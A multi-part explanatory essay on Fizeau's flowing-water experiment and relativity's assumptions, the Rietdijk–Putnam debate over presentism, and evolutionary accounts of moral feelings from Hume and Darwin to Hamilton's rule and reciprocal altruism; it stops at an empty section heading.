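In *On the Effect of the Motion of a Body upon the Velocity*, Fizeau describes sending two beams of sunlight through parallel glass tubes about a meter and a half long, in which water ran in opposite directions at up to seven meters per second. A mirror at the far end returned each beam through the other tube, so one beam traveled with the current both ways and the other against it. Because each beam passed through both tubes, any difference in temperature or pressure between the tubes affected both beams equally. The recombined beams formed interference fringes, which shifted when the water flowed.

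Light travels through still water at *c* divided by the refractive index, which is about 1.33. That is roughly 225,000 kilometers per second; call it *s*. If the water flows at speed *w*, the formula for combining speeds gives (*s* + *w*)/(1 + *nsw*). Since *w* is tiny compared with *s*, this is very nearly

*s* + *w*(1 − *ns*²).

The water thus adds a fraction *f* = 1 − *ns*² of its own speed to the light's. If *n* is zero, the water adds its full speed. If *n* is 1/*c*², then *ns*² is 1/1.33², or 0.57, and the water adds only 0.43 of its speed. Fresnel proposed this fraction in 1818, although in his formula *n* stood for the refractive index.

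If the water had added its full speed to the light's, Fizeau's fringes would have shifted by 0.46 of a fringe's width. His nineteen readings averaged 0.23, and the largest was 0.307, so *f* was about a half. Rearranging the formula gives *n* = (1 − *f*)/*s*², and 1/√*n* is then about 319,000 kilometers per second, some 6 percent above the speed of light in a vacuum. Fizeau knew of an error that could account for the difference. He had calculated the average speed of the water, but the light passed through the middle of the tubes, where water flows faster. If it flowed 15 percent faster there, the discrepancy would disappear.

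Michelson and Morley, in *Influence of Motion of the Medium on the Velocity of Light*, called Fizeau's experiment the only work of any consequence on the subject, and they repeated it in 1886 with better apparatus. MathPages' *Fresnel's Drag Coefficient and Dispersion* gives their drag coefficient as 0.434 ± 0.02, which puts the top speed, 1/√*n*, between about 294,000 and 305,000 kilometers per second. A physicist who had Ignatowsky's formulas could therefore have used sunlight and flowing water to rule out *n* = 0 and find the top speed to within 2 percent.

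Nobody read the experiment this way at the time. Fizeau wanted to decide among three hypotheses about the ether inside a moving body. If the ether moved fully with the body, light would gain the water's whole speed. If the ether stayed still, light would gain nothing. Fresnel thought the body carried part of the ether along, so light would gain a fraction of the water's speed. *The drag coefficient from Fresnel to Laue* (Janssen, 2013) explains how he arrived at the fraction. He took a high refractive index to mean that a substance contains denser ether than empty space, and supposed that a moving body carries only the excess. In water the excess is 0.43 of the total. For Fresnel this number described the ether in water, so he had no reason to question how speeds combine.

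Fizeau was more confident of Fresnel's law than of the mechanism. In his first announcement, *The Hypotheses Relating to the Luminous Æther*, he warned that the conception might seem so "extraordinary" that physicists would want further proof. Janssen shows that they had good reason to, because the refractive index varies with color, so on Fresnel's account water would have to drag different amounts of ether for red and blue light. In 1892 Lorentz derived the fraction from the interaction of light with charged particles in the water, with the ether completely still. In 1907 Max Laue showed that it follows from the way velocities combine in Einstein's theory. *Lorentz, Poincaré, and Einstein* (2025), which traces this and several related formulas through the three physicists' work, argues that the premises changed even though the algebra stayed similar.

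My calculation of *n* would not have persuaded Fresnel, because it relies on a premise that he had no reason to accept. It assumes that light moves at 225,000 kilometers per second relative to the water, as measured by clocks and rulers moving with the water, however fast the water flows. This follows if the principle of relativity holds for light. But if there is an ether with its own state of motion, still water and flowing water are physically different, and the speed of light relative to the water could differ between them. Only someone who already thinks that light obeys the principle of relativity can infer *n* from the fringes.

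### Where the assumptions come from

It took experience to establish that principle. Norton recalls an ancient objection that if the earth moved, people would notice. Newtonians could reply that steady motion has no noticeable effects, but they had learned this from how bodies behave. A universe with a true state of rest that any traveler could detect is coherent, and nineteenth-century physicists expected light to reveal such a state.

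The other assumptions are in much the same position. Galiautdinov lists the uniformity of space and time, the equivalence of directions and the existence of inertial frames among the things that people "discovered". He gives the scale, about 10⁻¹⁸ meters, down to which space is known to be continuous. His derivation also leaves out gravity. In Einstein's later theory of gravitation, inertial frames exist only approximately and in small regions, so one of the derivation's starting points is not strictly true.

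The derivation can still work without one of its assumptions. In *Voigt transformations in retrospect*, Chashchina, Dudisheva and Silagadze describe a generalization of relativity in which directions are not all equivalent. It has an extra constant, which they expect to be very small. Someone who doubted that all directions are alike would therefore have two numbers to measure instead of one.

The argument with the spring guns works only if each frame sets its distant clocks by a convention that treats both directions alike. Einstein used light for this, but Galiautdinov notes that two identical balls also work. A spring at the midpoint between the clocks pushes the balls apart, and each clock starts from the same reading when a ball reaches it.

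### Whether anyone could have found it earlier

The derivation needs more than pure thought, but little that a well-informed person in the seventeenth century lacked. Galileo had already argued that people below deck can't tell whether a ship is at rest or sailing smoothly. Gannett (2007), in *Nothing but Relativity, Redux*, shows that the argument doesn't need calculus. He replaces the assumption that the conversion between frames is smooth with a weaker one, that it never sends a limited region of space and time to infinity, and proves from this and uniformity that the conversion must be linear. He concludes that Galileo probably had the tools to derive relativity.

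The mathematician Hermann Minkowski, who had taught Einstein in Zurich, suggested in his 1908 lecture *Space and Time* that an imaginative mathematician might have guessed that nature has a finite top speed, *c*. He compared the changes of reference frame that leave Newton's laws unchanged with those that follow from a finite *c*. The Newtonian changes are the limiting case in which *c* is infinite, and Minkowski found the finite case easier to understand mathematically. He said that guessing it would have been "an extraordinary triumph for pure mathematics", but that mathematicians had shown only "staircase wit", the clever reply that comes to mind on the way out.

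It is not obvious why a finite *c* should be easier to understand than an infinite one. The Net Advance of Physics' *Space and Time*, an annotated version of the lecture, suggests that mathematicians were uneasy about infinities. Minkowski's lead-up suggests another reason. In Newton's mechanics, one rule keeps the three axes of space perpendicular, and an unrelated rule lets the time axis tilt freely. Minkowski asked what these rules had to do with each other, and then introduced the expression *c*²*t*² − *x*² − *y*² − *z*², which connects them. A mathematician who disliked having two unrelated rules might well have tried this expression.

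Still, Minkowski claimed only that someone could have had the idea. He began the same lecture by saying that his views of space and time came from experimental physics, "and therein lies their strength". He also did not reach them by the route he described. Walter (2014) examined his publications and research notes in *The historical origins of spacetime* and found no direct role for group theory, the branch of mathematics that his story relies on. Minkowski had studied the theory of electrons in a seminar in 1905 and built on Poincaré's attempt to make gravitation fit the principle of relativity.

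The people who derived relativity without light also already knew the answer. Ignatowsky, the earliest one Gannett mentions, was asking whether the formulas then in use were the only ones possible. So it is hard to tell how likely anyone was to keep the coefficient *C* without a hint that it might matter.

In 1887 Woldemar Voigt came across part of the answer in a paper on the Doppler effect. He required light waves to obey the same equation, with the same speed, in a moving frame, and this led him to the position-dependent time that Lorentz later called local time. Chashchina and colleagues report that the paper had no influence on the development of relativity. They warn against treating it as a discovery that others overlooked, because modern readers see things in it that neither Voigt nor his contemporaries could. Voigt started from the physics of waves, so his case doesn't show what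 pure mathematics could have done. But it does suggest that people can know a formula for years without suspecting that it concerns time.

Norton writes that special relativity "could not arise" before nineteenth-century electrodynamics. Newton's theory worked for falling apples and slowly orbiting planets, but electrodynamics was the first theory to deal with extremely fast motion. The small size of relativistic effects at lower speeds supports his claim. At the earth's orbital speed, *nv*² is one part in a hundred million if *n* is 1/*c*². A clock moving at that speed would lose about a sixth of a second in a year, far too little for anyone in Galileo's time to detect.

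Norton says in *history of special relativity* that before Maxwell, no examination of clocks and simultaneity could "properly lead" to the theory. This is a weaker claim than that nobody could have conceived of it earlier, which would go too far given how elementary the derivation is. Gannett agrees with Norton's weaker claim, and writes that if Galileo had found the formulas, he would have used Occam's razor to discard the version with a top speed as a needless complication.

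I think that last step is too quick. Simplicity is a good reason to use *n* = 0 in calculations when nothing measurable depends on the difference, but a weaker reason to believe that *n* is exactly zero. Someone deriving this in the seventeenth century could have said that *n* was too small to notice and left its value open, as astronomers did with the masses of planets they couldn't yet weigh. This would have fallen well short of relativity, but it would have made it hard to maintain that everyone must agree about which distant events are simultaneous, because whether they agreed would have depended on a number nobody had measured. They would also have known to look for cases in which two speeds combine to less than their sum.

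## Whether relativity shows that past and future are real

Presentists hold that only the present is real, so although Julius Caesar did exist and the solar eclipse of 2045 will happen, neither is real. Eternalists hold that both are as real as anything in the present, and that "now" only picks out the speaker's position in time, as "here" does in space.

Newton's absolute time made presentism easy to state. In his physics, all observers agree on which events are simultaneous, and if A is simultaneous with B and B with C, then A is simultaneous with C. Simultaneity therefore divides the history of the universe into layers, one for each moment, with every event in exactly one layer. A presentist could identify the present with one definite layer, and say that only this layer exists and that which layer it is keeps changing. Newton's laws didn't imply this, and an eternalist could accept the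 same layers and say that all of them are real.

Some philosophers suspect that presentists and eternalists don't really disagree. Both sides deny "dinosaurs exist" if it means that dinosaurs exist now, and accept it if it means that they existed, exist or will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* (2001) lists several authors who think the dispute may be only verbal. In *A Defense of Presentism in a Relativistic Setting* (2000), Mark Hinchliff answers with an image from the philosopher Craig Callender, in which every event in history has a light bulb that is lit if the event is real. The two sides can then disagree about whether any bulbs are lit other than those lit *now*.

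### Two walkers and a distant galaxy

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose used the Andromeda galaxy to show how relativity creates a problem for presentists. The galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. For simplicity, suppose it is at rest relative to the earth. Alice and Bob pass each other on the street at 1.5 meters per second, Alice walking toward the galaxy and Bob away from it, while Ted sits on a bench beside them.

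The formula for time in a moving frame gives a difference of *vx*/*c*² between a walker's "now" at distance *x* and Ted's. Here *v*/*c* is 5 × 10⁻⁹ and *x*/*c* is 2.5 million years, so the difference is 0.0125 years, or about four and a half days. Alice's "now" on Andromeda is that much later than Ted's, and Bob's is that much earlier. If the Andromedans launch a fleet to invade the earth at Ted's "now", the fleet left days ago in Alice's frame and won't leave for days in Bob's.

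None of them can see the launch, because its light will take 2.5 million years to arrive, and nothing they do can affect it. Still, Penrose found it hard to understand how the Andromedans' decision could be open for Bob if it was already settled for Alice.

The problem grows if, at the moment that is "now" for Alice, an Andromedan called Carol is walking toward the earth, also at 1.5 meters per second. In Carol's frame, the events happening on the earth now are nine days after the meeting on the street by Ted's calendar. So if Carol is real for Alice, and those events are real for Carol, Alice seems to have to accept that part of her own future is real. With other speeds and distances, the same argument can apply to any event in her future.

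### The premises of the argument

The Dutch physicist Wim Rietdijk published an argument of this kind in 1966. Hilary Putnam's *Time and Physical Geometry* (1967) gives the version that philosophers discuss most. One can set it out as follows.

1. Whatever is simultaneous with an observer, in that observer's own frame, is real for that observer.
2. No observer is privileged, so if this rule holds for one observer, it holds for all.
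3. "Real for" is transitive: if B is real for A, and C is real for B, then C is real for A.
4. For any event in A's future, there can be an observer B who is simultaneous with A in A's frame, while the event is simultaneous with B in B's frame.
5. Therefore every event in A's future is real for A.

The same reasoning applies to the past. Putnam counted any physical system as an observer, so there would be enough observers to connect all events.

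Only the claim about simultaneity (4) comes from physics. The other premises link it to the conclusion. The rule that what is simultaneous is real comes from presentism. Putnam began with the full presentist thesis, that all and *only* the things that exist now are real, and derived the contradiction that some future events would be both real and not real. He then dropped the "only" from the thesis.

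Putnam treated transitivity as part of what it means for no observer to be privileged, which makes his principle sound like Einstein's principle of relativity. But Einstein's principle concerns the laws of physics. It doesn't require observers to agree about everything, and they disagree about lengths and kinetic energies. *The Rietdijk–Putnam–Maxwell Argument*, a survey of eleven objections, mentions William Lane Craig's suggestion that "One Common Reality" would have been a better name for Putnam's principle. Putnam might have been right to believe in one common reality, but Einstein's principle doesn't imply it.

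One can also state the argument without transitivity. Jan Czerniawski (2019), in *Time and Physical Geometry*, a paper that borrows Putnam's title, treats being real as a property that a thing has or lacks, not as a relation to anyone. On this version, if an observer is real, so is everything simultaneous with that observer in the observer's frame. Putnam insisted that he meant "real" in this ordinary sense. Anyone who accepts it has to block the argument in some way other than denying transitivity, perhaps by saying that Alice's frame determines what is real and Carol's doesn't. Czerniawski thinks a presentist can say this. He argues that Putnam read too much into the principle of relativity, since frames that are equivalent for the laws of physics need not be equivalent for every purpose.

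Rietdijk concluded instead that everything is determined in advance and nobody has free will, but this doesn't follow. Determinism is the claim that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time allow only one state at any later time. Suppose an electron is equally likely to be found with its spin up or down tomorrow, and nothing about today's world settles which. An eternalist can say that tomorrow's result is real without saying that anything today determines it.

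Putnam claimed that the problem of the reality of the future had been "solved by physics and not by philosophy". He overstated the role of physics, since most of his premises were philosophical.

### Changing what counts as present

Christian Wüthrich (2012), in *The fate of presentism in modern physics*, classifies presentist replies by whether they make presentism compatible with special relativity and whether they make it compatible with fundamental physics as a whole. He sets aside two of the four combinations. He knows of nobody who has argued in print that presentism fits special relativity but conflicts with the rest of physics, and a presentist who accepts a conflict with both has given up the modest requirement that philosophy not contradict well-established science. The remaining presentists either reconcile presentism with special relativity or reject special relativity in favor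 of a better physical theory.

Presentism can be reconciled with relativity by letting existence depend on the frame of reference. Before Einstein, people thought simultaneity was a relation between two events, but it turned out to involve a frame too. Perhaps the same is true of "real for". Carol would then exist in Alice's frame, and the earth nine days later would exist in Carol's, but it would not follow that the later earth exists in Alice's. Hinchliff mentioned this option in 1996, noting that a presentist can deny transitivity, and the philosopher Kit Fine has worked out a view of this kind. The logician Kurt Gödel objected that one cannot relativize existence "without destroying its meaning completely", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that thoughtful people might once have said the same of simultaneity.

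The consequences are still hard to accept, and Callender calls relativized existence "more or less nonsense". Wüthrich observes that when two people walk toward each other, almost nothing distant that exists for one exists for the other. Bob could change whether the fleet has left just by turning around, and change it back by turning again. The earth reverses its direction around the sun every six months, at a speed that can shift the present on Andromeda by centuries.

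Hinchliff now prefers a present that doesn't depend on anyone's motion. On his *cone model*, the present consists of the events whose light is reaching a person here and now. Physicists call these events the surface of the past light cone, because they form a cone on a diagram with time running upward. Alice, Bob and Ted would then agree about what exists on Andromeda, since they all see the same thing when they look up. But they see the galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago. Microwave radiation released billions of years ago, in the early universe, also reaches the earth today, so its release would be present too.

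Hinchliff replies that special relativity doesn't fix how many years ago this happened. If there is a correct answer, there must be a privileged frame, and presentists can go back to their original view. If there isn't, critics can't use the number against him. The reply is ingenious, but the objection doesn't need a number of years. In every frame, light leaves its source before it arrives, so the cone model counts as present some events that everyone agrees are earlier than now. Hinchliff admits this and gives up the principle that nothing present is earlier than anything else present. He argues that the principle applied to a world in which time was separate from space. He also has to accept that someone can be in our present while we are not in theirs. A person who accepts all this may no longer believe what presentists believed.

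### A past and future without a shared present

Howard Stein replied to Rietdijk and Putnam in 1968, and in 1991 he proved a related theorem in *On Relativity Theory and Openness of the Future*. He asked whether relativity leaves room for *becoming*, the idea that events become settled as time passes. He started from an event's past light cone, on which all observers agree, rather than from simultaneity. The events in or on this cone are those that could have affected the given event by means of light or a slower signal.

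Stein looked for a relation that could mean "*y* has already become, as of *x*". He required that:

- one can define the relation from the geometry of spacetime and a direction of time;
- every event has become as of itself;
- the relation is transitive;
- whatever can affect an event has become as of that event;
- for every event, there is something that has not yet become.

Only one relation meets all these requirements, and under it an event has become as of *x* if and only if it lies in or on the past light cone of *x*.

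To see why, suppose that some event too far away to exchange signals with *x* had become as of *x*. Stein assumed that the geometry has no natural unit of length or time, so nothing in it distinguishes one such event from another. All of them would then have become as of *x*. But any event in the future of *x* can be reached from *x* in two steps, each between events too far apart to exchange signals, like the steps from Alice to Carol and back to the earth. By transitivity, the entire future would have become, which contradicts the last requirement. If the extra event were in the future of *x* instead, a similar argument would again imply that everything is settled.

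Stein thus kept transitivity and privileged no observer, yet avoided Putnam's conclusion. When Alice and Bob meet, the launch has not yet become real for either of them, whichever way they are walking.

On Stein's account, no two events share a present, because two different events never lie in each other's past light cones. Callender thinks this is too little, so he adds a requirement that at least one event share its present with another, which he calls "the thinnest requirement one might put on becoming". No relation satisfies both this requirement and all of Stein's. Anyone who keeps Callender's requirement has to give up Stein's last one, that for every event there is another that has not yet become as of it. The only relation left is one that holds between all events. Every event has then become as of every other, which turns Stein's theorem into an argument for eternalism.

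Putnam had already considered letting the light cone decide what is settled, and he noticed the odd consequence that an event could come to have happened without its ever being true that it was happening. In 2.5 million years the launch will be in the earth's past, but it will never have been in the earth's present. Stein answered that in relativity the present tense doesn't apply to distant things. This is reasonable for someone who wants only an open future, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that only the present exists. Since Stein counts the past as settled, his view is closer to the growing-block theory, with a separate block for every event.

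Hanoch Ben-Yami (2015), in *Causal Order, Temporal Order, and Becoming in Special Relativity*, arrives at the same relation through a different argument. He thinks Stein gave no good reason for using the light cone to determine what has happened, and he finds one in the work of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. For Reichenbach, one event is earlier than another only if it could influence the other. Distant events that can't influence each other have no objective order in time, not even relative to an observer, and people can order them only by convention.

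Einstein defined simultaneity using light signals, stipulating that light takes as long to go out as to come back. Reichenbach thought one could divide the round-trip time in other proportions, provided that light never arrives before it leaves. Any moment in about five million years of Andromeda's history could then count as simultaneous with Alice and Bob's meeting, because Andromeda is so far away. The four and a half days in Penrose's example would merely reflect one way of assigning dates. If Reichenbach is right, Putnam's argument fails at the start, because "Carol is simultaneous with Alice" doesn't state a fact from which anything about reality could follow.

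Philosophers disagree about whether simultaneity is conventional. In 1977 David Malament proved that Einstein's definition is the only suitable one that can be constructed from an observer's path and facts about which events could be causally connected. Ben-Yami replies that Malament considered only whether two events could be connected and ignored which could influence which. He argues that including the direction makes other definitions possible.

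Even if Ben-Yami is right, conventionality creates a problem for presentists. If convention determines which distant events are present, and only present events exist, then convention also determines which distant things exist. A presentist could avoid this by saying that only the here and now exists, but Stein described that position as a form of solipsism. Robert Weingard has even used conventionality to argue for eternalism. He argues that if all the events that could count as present are equally good candidates, a presentist should accept them all as real, and that applying the same reasoning from those events makes the rest of history real too. Ben-Yami's reply was meant to show that events can still come to pass, and it supports that claim much better than it supports presentism.

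### Restoring a shared present

A presentist can also insist that one frame is special. On *neo-Lorentzian* views, there is a true state of rest, as Lorentz believed, and clocks slow down and rulers shrink when they move relative to it. Everybody still measures the same speed for light, so no experiment reveals which frame is true. Carol's judgments about what is happening on the earth may then be wrong. The logician Arthur Prior thought it "perfectly respectable" to conclude that people sometimes cannot find out whether a distant event is happening or has already happened.

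The reply that an undetectable fact is not a fact relies on verificationism, which most philosophers have abandoned. Prior gave the example of someone who sees as purple what others see as red. We understand this possibility even if no test could confirm it.

Wüthrich has better objections. The privileged frame explains no observation, so a theory without it is simpler. It also makes the principle of relativity look like an accident, since the laws happen to make the frame undetectable. Most seriously, presentists usually defend their view by citing a strong intuition that only the present is real. If no physical process is sensitive to the privileged frame, human brains aren't either, and people would have the same intuition if the frame did not exist. The intuition is therefore poor evidence for the frame. This objection has less force against Hinchliff, who also supports presentism because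 he thinks it solves a puzzle about how one thing can have different properties at different times.

General relativity may help the presentist by giving physics another use for a special frame. Cosmologists describe the universe at the largest scales with models in which matter is spread evenly and looks the same in every direction. These models have a natural division of history into layers, because only one division gives space the same curvature throughout each layer. Physicists call the time that orders these layers *cosmic time* and use it when they give the age of the universe. In the 1930s the physicist James Jeans welcomed it because he thought it allowed people to believe again that past, present and future are objective.

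Czerniawski extends Putnam's argument to general relativity by linking distant events through a chain of observers, each close enough to the next for special relativity to be nearly correct. But the extended argument doesn't refute someone who relies on cosmic time, because it still treats all observers as equals.

But matter in the actual universe is spread unevenly, so defining cosmic time requires averaging over large regions, and Gödel noted that the size of the regions is partly an arbitrary choice. That doesn't matter for dating the early universe, but it would be strange if what exists depended on it. Gödel also found solutions to Einstein's equations in which matter rotates and no such layers exist. Nobody's sense of the present responds to the average curvature of space, and cosmic time also differs from the time that people on earth would get by synchronizing clocks in their own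 frame. The sun moves at about 370 kilometers per second relative to the cosmic microwave background, partly away from Andromeda, so the moments in Andromeda that count as "now" under the two definitions are more than two thousand years apart.

Presentists may also find a reply to the argument from relativity in quantum mechanics. Physicists can prepare two electrons in a shared state in which measuring their spins along the same axis always gives opposite results, however far apart the electrons are. On the textbook account, measuring either electron makes the shared state *collapse* instantly, which changes the state of the other.

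Suppose a laboratory on the left measures one electron along a vertical axis, and a laboratory on the right measures the other along a horizontal axis, so far away that light cannot travel between the two measurements. In one frame the left laboratory goes first, and the electron on the right then has a definite vertical spin until the right laboratory measures it. In another frame the right laboratory goes first, and the electron on the left has a definite horizontal spin until the left laboratory measures it. The two histories contain the same results but differ in which spins the electrons have between the measurements. If collapse is a real physical event, it seems that at most one history can be correct, which would make the frame with the correct order special. After experiments confirmed the quantum correlations, the philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1982 that the results gave physicists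 a reason to return to Lorentz's view.

This reply is more promising than the purely neo-Lorentzian one because its reason for a special frame doesn't rest on intuitions about time. It does depend on what quantum mechanics describes, which is unsettled. Most collapse theories need a preferred frame, as does Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions. But many-worlds theories have no collapse, and Roderich Tumulka has constructed a collapse theory that respects relativity. Nobody can use the correlations to send a signal, so the frame would remain hidden, and a 2008 test found no evidence of one. Callender adds that even if quantum mechanics requires a special way of slicing up history, we would still have to explain why those slices are the moments at which things come into existence.

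### What relativity took away

Wüthrich concludes that special relativity does not rule out presentism but that its prospects are "quite grim". Every version he considers requires either speculative physics or a present so strange that it no longer matches the intuition it was meant to protect. Callender is more confident. In 2000 he called the argument of Rietdijk and Putnam "eminently sensible", apart from some quibbles, and in 2017 he said that with a few details tidied up it is "utterly convincing". Both philosophers rely partly on views about what a present has to be like. Callender's addition to Stein's theorem, that an event must share its present with another, is very plausible, but no observation could show that it is true.

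Putnam's linking premises are that whatever is simultaneous with an observer is real, that all observers are equals, and that whatever is real for someone real is real. In Newton's universe, where simultaneity is absolute, a presentist can accept all three, because each step leads only to another event at the same moment. Putnam recognized this, remarking that if the world had been different, nobody could have raised these objections. The discovery that simultaneity depends on motion made the premises incompatible with presentism, so a presentist now has to reject one of them or find a new basis for absolute simultaneity. No experiment has determined which premise is false, or whether to keep them all and accept that the future is real. Putnam later gave up his own answer, and in 2008 he called the question of whether the past and future are real a "pseudo-question".

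## How natural selection came to explain moral feelings

Philosophers had a detailed account of moral feelings long before biologists studied them. David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone cannot make anyone approve or disapprove of an action. Reason can establish that a drink is poisoned, but a person who cared about nobody would see nothing wrong with serving it. Hume traced moral judgments to *sympathy*, by which he meant people's tendency to pick up one another's feelings. In his account, someone who sees a stranger wince infers that he is in pain, and the idea of that pain becomes vivid enough to hurt a little. She also takes pleasure in a man's kindness because it pleases the people around him, and this pleasure is her moral approval.

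We feel more sympathy for people close to us. Hume remarked that a man naturally loves his children better than his nephews, his nephews better than his cousins, and his cousins better than strangers. He thought people correct for this when they judge character, much as they allow for distance when they judge size.

Adam Smith gave imagination a larger part in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). We can blush for someone who doesn't notice his own rudeness, so we must be imagining ourselves in his place rather than catching his feelings. Smith thought we judge our own conduct by imagining how an *impartial spectator* would react to it. He described a man who would lose a night's sleep if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the thought of letting all those people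 die to save his finger. Smith thought benevolence was too weak to explain this horror, and attributed it to the imagined spectator, or conscience.

Hume thought people help each other out of self-interest as well as sympathy. In his example, two farmers whose corn ripens on different days would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, even if neither is fond of the other. But if neither trusts the other to return the favor, both lose part of their crop. Hume thought people learn to help in such cases because they expect the exchange to continue, and he explained promises the same way.

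Hume and Smith drew on history and on the people they knew, and Hume presented the *Treatise* as an attempt to bring the experimental method into moral subjects. But they could not say much about why people have moral feelings. Smith attributed them to the Author of nature, and Hume wrote in 1751 that it was "needless" to ask why we have fellow-feeling, since every inquiry into causes has to stop somewhere.

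### From social instincts to conscience

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin agreed with earlier writers that the moral sense is by far the most important difference between people and other animals, but he thought it could have developed from instincts that both share.

Darwin started with social instincts. Animals that live in groups enjoy company, warn each other of danger and sometimes defend each other. Memory then makes regret possible. Hunger and fear are intense but pass quickly, whereas the social instincts are always present. An animal that could remember abandoning a companion out of fear would compare a faded fear with an attachment it still felt, and would be dissatisfied. Darwin's example was a migrating bird that deserts her late brood because the urge to fly south is stronger at that moment. He wrote that if she had a human memory, she would suffer agonies of remorse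 when she arrived. Language allows members of a group to tell one another what they expect, so praise and blame begin to guide conduct, and habit strengthens their influence.

John Stuart Mill held that people acquire their moral feelings during their lives. Darwin thought this very unlikely if other animals inherit their social feelings, and he predicted that later readers would see Mill's neglect of inherited mental qualities as "a most serious blemish".

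Darwin thought that intelligent social animals could develop a morality different from ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. These people would still have a conscience, but they would feel that different acts were right. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *The Times* condemned the theory for undermining the social order, and the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that it made the brutality of bees moral. But Darwin was describing what such people would feel, and he did not say that they would be right.

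Darwin himself raised a harder problem. A man who would rather die than betray his comrades will often leave no children to inherit his character. Darwin suggested that tribes with many such men would defeat other tribes, and that people would learn to help others because they usually received help in return. But within a tribe, the selfish would still seem likely to leave more descendants than the brave.

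### Why animals help relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed how a gene for helping others could spread even if it harms the helper. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives often benefits copies of itself. Natural selection favors the help if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and *r* is their relatedness. Roughly, *r* is the chance that a particular gene in the helper is also in the recipient because they inherited it from a recent common ancestor.

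For full siblings *r* is 0.5, because whichever parent gave me the gene had an even chance of giving my sister the same copy. If I have one fewer child because I helped her, the rule favours helping only if she has more than two extra children as a result. For a first cousin, the gene must have come from the parent through whom we are related (a chance of one half), that parent's sibling must also carry it (another half), and the sibling must have passed it on (another half). So *r* is 0.125, and my cousin would need more than eight extra children. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said that he wouldn't lay down his life for his brother but would for "two brothers or eight cousins", the numbers at which the expected loss and gain in copies of the gene are equal.

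Red squirrels in the Yukon offer an unusually clean test of whether kinship explains adoption, because they live alone. In a species that lives in groups, an animal that adopts an orphan may benefit from a larger group, and most of the orphans it meets are relatives. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, report on 2,230 litters that researchers followed over 19 years. The researchers recorded almost 55,000 instances of behavior. Excluding mating and contact within families, only 307 involved physical contact between adults, and all of these were territorial chases.

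Five mothers each adopted an orphan, and every orphan was a relative. Most of the nursing females nearby were not related to the orphans, so the probability that all five adopters would be kin by chance was about 1 percent. In another 29 cases, a mother died and a nursing female lived close enough to adopt from her litter, but none did. Only two of those 29 litters had a relative nearby.

Gorrell and colleagues could also calculate the terms of the rule, because they knew how survival fell as litters grew. They defined *b* as the orphan's chance of surviving until spring in its new litter, and *c* as the expected loss among the mother's own young, halved because she shares half her genes with them. One adopter had just lost her own litter, so *c* was zero. The orphan had about a 35 percent chance of survival and was related to her by at least 0.125, which gives a gain of 0.044. Two adopters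 with two young of their own gained only 0.0002. The two related females who did not adopt each had three young and would have lost 0.022 by adopting.

The rule is therefore right in all seven cases, though two of the margins are too small to mean much. It is less accurate in predicting how many orphans the squirrels adopted. By the same calculations, the two females who had lost their litters would have gained more by adopting two orphans than one, but each adopted only one, even though more orphans were probably available.

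Such tests are rare. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that helping at others' nests lowers a bird's chance of survival, and they note that hardly anyone has tested the rule in vertebrates that breed cooperatively. One reason is that costs and benefits are hard to measure. Biologists often estimate them by fitting a straight line to data on helping and numbers of offspring, as Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*. The rule then always matches the change that produced the data, so it predicts nothing new, and a straight line is misleading if help is useful only up to a point. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) derives a more general rule with extra terms for such cases. The squirrel study was a test the rule could have failed, because it estimated costs and benefits from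 survival in litters of different sizes, not from the adoptions themselves.

### Why animals and people help others

Hamilton's rule doesn't explain why Hume's farmers would help each other, since they need not be related. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection can favor *reciprocal altruism*, in which an animal helps others that are likely to help it later.

Suppose that when a farmer helps his neighbor for a day, he loses 1 and the neighbor gains 3. If both help, each gains a net 2. In a single season, each does better by not helping, whatever the other does, so neither helps and both get nothing. If they are neighbors for ten seasons and both play *tit-for-tat*, which means helping in the first season and then copying what the other did the season before, each ends up with 20. A farmer who never helps gets 3 from a tit-for-tat neighbor in the first season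 and nothing afterward.

If the farmers knew which season was the last, they would have no reason to help in it, and then no reason to help in the season before, and so on back to the start. So the end has to be uncertain. If the chance of another season is always *w*, two tit-for-tat players can each expect (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total, while someone who never helps can expect only *b*. Helping pays better when *w* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is one third here.

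Animals and people can often find a better partner, which is simpler than retaliating. Theories of *partner choice* explain generosity and fairness as ways to attract partners. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model of this kind to explain why moral rules so often feel like duties that allow no exceptions. In their model, people decide whom to trust based on how others have behaved before. Returning a favor means giving up *c* now but earns the next person's trust, which is worth *b*. Returning it is therefore worthwhile for anyone who values the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the present one, the same ratio as in the farmers' game.

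In a model by Lie-Panis and colleagues, people can contribute to a common project before anyone has to trust them. Some face real hardship, such as illness, and excusing them would be better for everyone, but others can't always tell hardship from laziness. A flexible norm excuses anyone who seems to have had a good reason, while a rigid norm excuses nobody. The flexible norm wastes less effort, but when excuses are easy to fake and many people are impatient, only the rigid norm keeps people cooperating. The researchers predict flexible rules among family and friends and strict ones among strangers. Hume made a similar point about property when he wrote that returning a fortune to a miser may harm the public, but that people benefit from a general rule that requires it.

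*Cultural group selection* revives Darwin's idea about tribes but applies it to learned norms rather than inherited instincts. Groups whose norms make their members cooperate may grow faster, win wars or attract imitators. Migration and intermarriage soon reduce genetic differences between neighboring groups. But cultural differences can last long enough for selection to act on them, because newcomers usually adopt local customs and people punish those who don't. On this theory, people inherit a readiness to learn norms, and much of what those norms require comes from their group's history.

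### Sixty societies

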